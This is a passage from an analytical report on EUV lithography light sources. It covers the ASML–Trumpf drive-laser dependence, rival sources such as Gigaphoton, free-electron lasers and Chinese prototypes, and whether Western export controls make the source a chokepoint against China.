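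In September 2026 Gigaphoton was still working on inspection sources and presented a compact, high-brightness version at a conference in Monterey, California. Its parent company is Komatsu, according to Evertiq's *Gigaphoton establishes new company in China*, an undated report on a reorganisation of Gigaphoton's Chinese business.

Two engineers from the 2015 scanner project, Tamotsu Abe and Hiroaki Nakarai, co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the 2026 presentation, so Gigaphoton has kept some of the people and skills it would need to build a scanner source. It would still have to go from a laboratory source of about 300 watts to a factory source of 600 watts or more, and ASML took about six years to get from its 250-watt source to the next generation.

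### Could another firm build the drive laser?

Mitsubishi Electric's work is the best evidence that companies other than Trumpf can build such a laser. With support from NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds energy and industrial research, its amplifiers reached 21 kilowatts on a test stand in 2013. Gigaphoton's older laser had been limited to about 10 kilowatts because the amplifiers began to oscillate on their own, a problem that Trumpf also faced. A new preamplifier from Mitsubishi doubled the output to 20 kilowatts, of which 14 reached the tin. For the pilot machine, the partners planned to use only Mitsubishi amplifiers and produce 27 kilowatts at the laser's exit.

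Trumpf's laser was at 30 kilowatts in 2018, according to Winston, so the Japanese laser was not far behind. Trumpf's is now at 40 kilowatts, and a more powerful model is following. Mitsubishi has had no scanner orders to pay for the same progress, and a laser on a test stand does not have to run for years as one in a factory does. A new supplier would also have to find its own way of blocking reflected light or license Trumpf's. Trumpf applied for a patent on its method in December 2013, and patents normally last 20 years from filing.

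ASML has given up some of its knowledge of the laser. It used to handle the laser's overall design and connect modules that Trumpf supplied, but found it impractical to keep a large team for that job. Trumpf now designs the complete laser. This was probably more efficient, but it makes "dual competence" harder to maintain because ASML no longer has its own design to give another manufacturer.

ASML therefore relies on a single supplier for the drive laser by choice, but it could not add a second one quickly. Trumpf and Cymer took about 13 years from their first contact to volume production in 2018. A newcomer should still need years, though fewer, because it would know that the method works and could hire people who had built such lasers.

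### What Trumpf and ASML need from each other

Trumpf's EUV division has one customer. The division's sales fell by 23 per cent, from €943 million in the year to June 2024 to €724 million in the year to June 2025, according to Machinery Market. Trumpf's annual report gives group sales of €5.17 billion and €4.33 billion for the same years, so EUV's share of group sales fell from about 18 per cent to about 17 per cent.

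ASML's own sales grew over roughly the same period, from about €28 billion in 2024 to nearly €33 billion in 2025. Trumpf's EUV business doesn't always grow with ASML, because ASML's purchases can rise and fall separately from its sales, and Trumpf has no other customer for the laser to offset those changes.

Business has since recovered. In July 2026 Trumpf reported preliminary group sales of €4.34 billion for the year to June and noticeable growth in EUV. Optics & Photonics News' *Trumpf Sees Signs of Recovery* (2026) links the demand to investment in AI infrastructure and advanced chips. Trumpf published its full results on 15 October. Operating profit rose eightfold, from €59 million the year before to roughly €470 million, according to Mikisch's *Trumpf ist wieder zurück in der Gewinnspur und verachtfacht seinen Betriebsgewinn* (2026). In November Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Bericht*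 (2026) reported that Trumpf was adding more than 200 jobs for its chip business.

If ASML and Trumpf parted, Trumpf would lose about a sixth of its sales and have a specialised factory without work. It had put about €250 million into EUV by 2017, a year before volume production began, and has a 34,000-square-metre building for these lasers at its headquarters in Ditzingen, near Stuttgart. ASML's payments to Trumpf equal only about 2 per cent of ASML's sales, but without the lasers it could not complete any new EUV scanners. Both companies therefore have strong reasons to keep the arrangement going, since leaving would do either of them great harm.

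The new laser keeps ASML and Trumpf tied to each other for another generation. ASML gave Trumpf an award for it in October 2025. At the time, Trumpf expected the first deliveries in 2026 (Trumpf 2025). Winston reported in September 2026 that series production had begun.

Trumpf has critical suppliers of its own. The beam enters and leaves the amplifiers through windows of synthetic diamond, which absorbs very little of the light and conducts heat well. The American company II-VI makes these windows and expanded production for Trumpf in 2018. For its seed lasers, Trumpf instead bought a majority stake in Access Laser.

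### What limits the number of scanners

Optics supply is the tightest limit on scanner production. ASML's annual report states that Carl Zeiss SMT's capacity limits how many lithography systems ASML can build. If Zeiss stopped supplying it for long, ASML "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". The report's warning about critical suppliers does not mention Trumpf. Losing the drive lasers would stop production of only EUV scanners, while Zeiss also supplies the optics for ASML's older machines.

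New capacity for optics takes years to build. Zeiss opened the first new building of an expansion in Oberkochen in July 2026, four years after breaking ground, according to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026). Demand is growing faster, and *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) reported in October that it was likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 and that customers were keen to secure orders as far ahead as 2030.

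Trumpf's output has apparently kept up with demand so far. ASML booked sales of 48 EUV scanners in 2025, each with one drive laser. A laser takes about ten weeks to assemble, so to match that rate Trumpf needs nine or ten in assembly at any time. It builds them all in Ditzingen, so a serious interruption there would still hurt supply.

The same is true of ASML's own sites. ASML manufactures in only a few places, including San Diego, and warns that it might have no alternative capacity after a major disruption and that it is not fully insured against the risk. Scanners already in use would keep running at first but would depend on stocks of spare parts. Some of ASML's suppliers, which it does not name, have already had disruptions from cyberattacks and shortages of raw materials.

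A shortage of optics makes source power more valuable. If Zeiss's output limits the number of scanners, chipmakers can get more exposures only by running each scanner faster. A year's production of 48 scanners would expose as many wafers at 330 an hour as 72 scanners would at 220.

### Free-electron lasers

A free-electron laser (FEL) would replace both the tin and the drive laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through a long row of magnets with alternating poles. The magnets make the electrons swing from side to side and give off light with the wavelength

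λ = (λᵤ / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here λᵤ is the distance over which the magnet pattern repeats, γ is an electron's energy divided by its rest energy, and K describes the strength of the magnets. If the pattern repeats every 3 centimetres and K is 1, producing light of 13.5 nanometres requires a γ of about 1,300, or an electron energy of about 660 million electronvolts. An accelerator of that energy is too large and expensive to install for each scanner.

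The start-up xLight therefore wants to feed many scanners from one accelerator. It describes this as turning light from a function of a single machine into a utility-scale service (Liang, 2026, *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*). The US government awarded the company $150 million in June 2026, and xLight is aiming for a working system in 2028. In August it was seeking an agreement with ASML.

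Shilov reported in September that ASML had decided to stay with tin. The decision makes good technical sense because ASML's 1,000-watt source already works in the laboratory, while xLight has yet to demonstrate a complete system.

Reliability is another difficulty for a shared source. When a tin source fails, only one scanner stops. If an accelerator fed ten scanners of the current type, each hour of downtime would mean 2,200 fewer wafer exposures. Chipmakers would want a second accelerator or tin sources in reserve, and either would reduce the savings. But an FEL would have no droplets, no tin debris and no collector for the plasma to wear out. The case for an FEL is strongest at very large factories, which can spread the cost of the accelerator and its backup over many scanners.

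Japanese researchers are interested too. KEK (2026), Japan's high-energy accelerator laboratory, lists 226 registrants for a January workshop on industrial FELs for EUV, 135 of them from companies. Hakaru Mizoguchi, who led the two Gigaphoton papers, chaired a session, and xLight's chief executive, Nicholas Kelez, gave a keynote.

A free-electron laser could give ASML a second kind of light source and make it less dependent on Trumpf. But if it replaced tin plasma completely, ASML would swap one sole supplier for another. The laser's developers also face the problem Gigaphoton had, because their light is useful for making chips only if it can enter one of ASML's scanners.

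## The light source as an export-control chokepoint

A chokepoint is a product with no ready substitute whose few makers lie within reach of governments able to withhold it. The argument that the EUV light source is a chokepoint rests on four claims:

1. EUV scanners need this source.
2. No substitute is ready.
3. Its makers are in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands.
4. Those governments can withhold it from China, and will.

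If all four hold, China cannot make chips with EUV light until it builds a source of its own. Nobody seriously disputes where the makers are. Only ASML's scanners need this particular source, and a Chinese scanner could use one of a different design. Zeiss's mirrors fit the definition of a chokepoint just as well, so China would also need comparable mirrors. The disputes are over what the law allows, how firmly the governments will hold to it, and how quickly China can catch up.

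### What the control lists cover

Western controls on lithography share a basis in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member states coordinate export restrictions on goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Bits&Chips, its list covers lithography equipment with a light source wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which includes EUV scanners without naming them. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides whether to grant a licence. The European Union copies the list into a binding regulation, but national authorities issue the licences, so the Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's scanners.

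The lists also cover parts. The American entry for chipmaking equipment, 3B001, includes "specially designed" components and accessories, according to Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a distributor's copy of the list. The EU entry with the same number has equivalent wording. A source module fits that description because it has no use outside an EUV scanner. Droplet generators, collectors and spare parts made for them also fit it, but an ordinary pump or valve that can be used in other machines may not.

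The drive laser probably counts as a specially designed component, but it would need an export licence even if it did not. A separate entry in the EU list covers carbon dioxide lasers with pulses of 10 microseconds or less and an average power above 2.5 kilowatts, and Trumpf's laser has 16 times that power.

Trumpf would therefore need a licence from the German export office, BAFA, to send a drive laser to China. It does not need a licence to send one to ASML in the Netherlands, because nearly all listed goods move freely within the EU. A general EU authorisation covers most exports to the United States, but spare parts for Taiwan or South Korea need a different one. This account is based on the rules because individual German licences are not public. Germany could block a direct sale to China, but it has no regular say over where ASML sends a finished scanner.

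### The scanner that never went to China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American campaign that followed. Officials first examined whether they could block the sale outright. US rules let them require a licence for many high-tech goods made abroad if American components made up more than 25 per cent of the value, so the Commerce Department audited the machine. Two people told Reuters about the audit, but only one, who was not named, said that the machine fell below the threshold. The government's next steps are consistent with that account.

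American officials turned to persuasion, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government did not grant a new licence within the usual eight-week period for considering a renewal, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine. The American ambassador confirmed the pressure the following January, according to Dutch News' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

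According to Reuters, the Dutch government made the legal decision to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. It had at first decided to allow the sales, but reversed that decision under US pressure. This contradicts Fortune (2024), which wrote that US rules imposed in 2019 had stopped the sales.

The refusal was still in place in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders in a series of meetings that he was concerned an EUV machine might have reached China. According to Malay Mail (2026), ASML replied that it had never shipped a machine there, or any component specially designed for one. It added that the machines weigh 180 tonnes and need constant upkeep by its own staff. Dutch News (2026) reports that nobody had made public any evidence for the suspicion.

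### Two American rules for foreign-made goods

The first question in American export law is whether an item falls under the Export Administration Regulations, as *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains. That document comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. A machine assembled in the Netherlands can fall under the regulations in two ways.

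One depends on its American content:

US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the finished item × 100

The Bureau of Industry and Security counts parts built into the machine and some items bundled with it, at fair market value. A part is "controlled" if it would itself need a licence for the machine's destination, so ordinary American screws and cables do not count. The usual threshold for China is 25 per cent.

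For some lithography equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security sets no minimum, so any controlled American content is enough to bring the equipment under US export rules. This zero threshold covers certain deep-ultraviolet scanners but not EUV ones, and it does not apply to equipment that the exporting country controls itself. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) describes the effect of this exemption. After the Dutch government put two older immersion models (deep-ultraviolet scanners that print through a film of water) on its own list, ASML had to apply for licences to The Hague instead of Washington.

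The other route is the foreign direct product rule. It applies to goods made abroad directly from American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment came from such technology. The share of American parts does not matter. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports from listed allied countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The exemption is a policy choice, so Washington could withdraw it.

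### How much leverage San Diego gives Washington

The San Diego business alone does not bring a scanner over the 25 per cent threshold. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* cites Chinese brokerage estimates that the light source accounts for 15 to 20 per cent of a lithography machine's value. For the $150 million scanner of 2019, that would be $22.5 million to $30 million, against a threshold of $37.5 million, and part of the light source's value is German. ASML also uses other American parts, so the estimates do not establish the total American share, but they make the reported audit result plausible.

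The US government has more direct power over what is made in San Diego. Anything that leaves the United States is subject to American export law, whatever its share of the final product. The Commerce Department could let modules, spare parts and technical data from San Diego go to the Netherlands only on condition that ASML sell no machine containing them to China. Moving production to Europe would not remove this risk, because the design would still be American technology and the direct product rule could apply to it. To avoid the restrictions, ASML would have to develop a new source without that technology, which would take years.

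This power is hard to use in full. Halting shipments from San Diego would also stop ASML from completing EUV scanners for Intel, Samsung and TSMC, whose chips American technology companies depend on. A condition on sales to China is a more credible threat, but ASML already sells no EUV scanners there.

The current debate over export controls is about deep-ultraviolet scanners. Cymer's San Diego operation matters less there, because ASML could replace its lasers with Gigaphoton's far more easily than it could replace the source in its EUV scanners.

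The American security review of the Cymer takeover probably does not explain Dutch cooperation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block a foreign purchase or attach conditions to it, cleared the deal before it closed in 2013. Its proceedings are confidential, and no export condition has become public. If the committee had obtained a veto over sales to China, officials in 2018 would hardly have needed an audit and months of lobbying to stop one scanner. The committee may still have secretly imposed a narrower condition, such as one on access to technology in San Diego.

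### The bill before Congress

A bill pending in December 2026 could legally require the United States to use much of this potential leverage. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied supplier countries 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, with one possible 90-day extension. If an ally did not comply and diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself.

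The bill would allow this for equipment with more than zero per cent American content, and would also let the department act by "indirectly restricting the end-use of essential components". A condition on San Diego's source modules would fit that wording, although the bill names neither ASML nor the source. Tom's Hardware notes that almost every advanced chipmaking tool relies on some American intellectual property, so a near-zero threshold would cover nearly all of them.

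The bill defines a chokepoint more strictly than politicians usually do. Equipment qualifies unless China and other "countries of concern" make enough of it to meet 75 per cent of their own demand, at a quality that would leave a Western chipmaker indifferent between their tool and the market leader's. Anything that already needs a licence is covered automatically, so EUV scanners and their specially designed parts would stay under control even if China could make them in that volume and at that quality.

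The larger change is to servicing. In 2024 the Biden administration was already pressing the Dutch to stop companies from maintaining machines they had sold to China before Dutch controls began. The MATCH Act would require licences for servicing at listed Chinese chip factories, with a policy of refusing them. It defines servicing to include repair, calibration, remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The Act would also cover exports to any facility of a Chinese company that develops chipmaking equipment. This could affect Chinese developers of light sources, who still buy some parts abroad.

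The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the MATCH Act, said in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) that the bill aimed to stop adversaries from buying chokepoint equipment "that they cannot build themselves". A House committee advanced its version on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. Yeh (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* that by early December supporters were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence act and pass it before the holiday recess. The final wording could still change.

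Although the Dutch government is willing to withhold EUV scanners from China, it rejects the bill as an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree on controls through consultation. The threatened revenue comes from deep-ultraviolet machines and their maintenance. China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

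### China's own light sources

In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype EUV source at an industrial fair. The company grew out of a Tsinghua University plasma laboratory in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Staff at the stand said that 90 per cent of the components were domestic and that mass production was three to five years away. TMTPost calls the prototype the first Chinese system to combine laser, tin droplets, collector, vacuum and controls in one working source.

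Langdao's product page lists a 1,000-watt drive laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that the page does not state where the company measured the light. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) reports a conversion efficiency of more than 2 per cent. A 1,000-watt laser at 2 per cent produces 20 watts of EUV light at the plasma. The source would have to collect and transmit three-quarters of that light to deliver 15 watts at the intermediate focus, whereas Cymer planned on about a quarter. The 15 watts are therefore probably light at the plasma. With Cymer's losses, the power at the intermediate focus would be about 4 or 5 watts.

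Even on the generous reading, ASML's strongest production source has 40 times the power of Langdao's. At 2 per cent conversion and the same losses, a 250-watt source would need a 50-kilowatt laser, more powerful than Trumpf's present model. The 100-hour run is also modest. Gigaphoton's source ran for almost six days at far higher power but never reached a chip factory. Langdao has yet to show dose control, a long collector life or steady operation at high power. In *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, Li (2026) names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles.

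Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects that the announcement was partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He says a Chinese deep-ultraviolet scanner drew attention a few years ago, but he still hasn't heard of anyone using it in mass production.

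A more serious challenge may come from a project that China has not publicized. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype of a complete EUV machine in Shenzhen. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government aimed to produce them by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. No power figure for the machine's light source is public. The project points to a gap in the chokepoint argument. Export law covers technical knowledge as well as equipment, but regulators can block the shipment of a 180-tonne machine far more easily than they can stop an engineer from changing jobs and using what they remember.

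Another former ASML light-source specialist, Nan Lin, leads work at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics on solid-state drive lasers, which would let China avoid copying Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser. In a paper from this group, *Experimental Study on EUV Radiation Characteristics*, Hu, He and colleagues (2025) fired a 1-micrometre laser at solid tin and measured a conversion efficiency of 3.42 per cent, well above Cymer's early results with a similar laser and target. At that efficiency, and with a quarter of the EUV light arriving, a 250-watt source would need about 29 kilowatts of laser light. But a block of tin throws off far more debris than droplets do, and the experiment did not involve hitting tens of thousands of targets a second.

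Discharge sources look less promising for scanners. In *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究*, Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2024) studied one in which a laser triggers an electrical discharge through tin, and their simulation gave a conversion efficiency of 0.23 per cent. At that rate, producing 1,000 watts of EUV light at the plasma, about what Cymer planned for a 250-watt source, would take roughly 435 kilowatts. They present such light as useful for mask inspection, microscopy and measurement, which need much less power.

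### Buying time or speeding up substitution

ASML argues that a blockade backfires by speeding up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in this view, but the mechanism is real. When Chinese chipmakers can buy ASML's machines, domestic toolmakers with weaker products have few customers and little money to improve them. A ban gives those toolmakers customers, whose orders fund improvements.

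The evidence so far suggests that the export controls on EUV are working. More than seven years after the Dutch licence lapsed, the best source China has shown in public is roughly comparable to Cymer's in 2011. Cymer and ASML took another seven years to reach 250 watts and volume production. China could move faster because it knows the method works and has hired people who have done it, but it also has to build the mirrors and the rest of the scanner.

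It is harder to judge how many of those years are due to the controls. China was already spending tens of billions of dollars to catch up in chipmaking before the refusal, so it would probably have pursued its own source anyway. But if it had had ASML's scanners in its factories, it would have been making chips with EUV light in the meantime, and its engineers could have studied working machines.

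ASML's warning is more convincing for deep-ultraviolet (DUV) equipment than for EUV. China already cannot buy an EUV scanner, so the MATCH Act could add little to its reasons for building one. But it can still buy many older DUV machines, and banning those sales would give Chinese toolmakers a market worth about a fifth of ASML's sales. Some of that revenue could pay for work on EUV.
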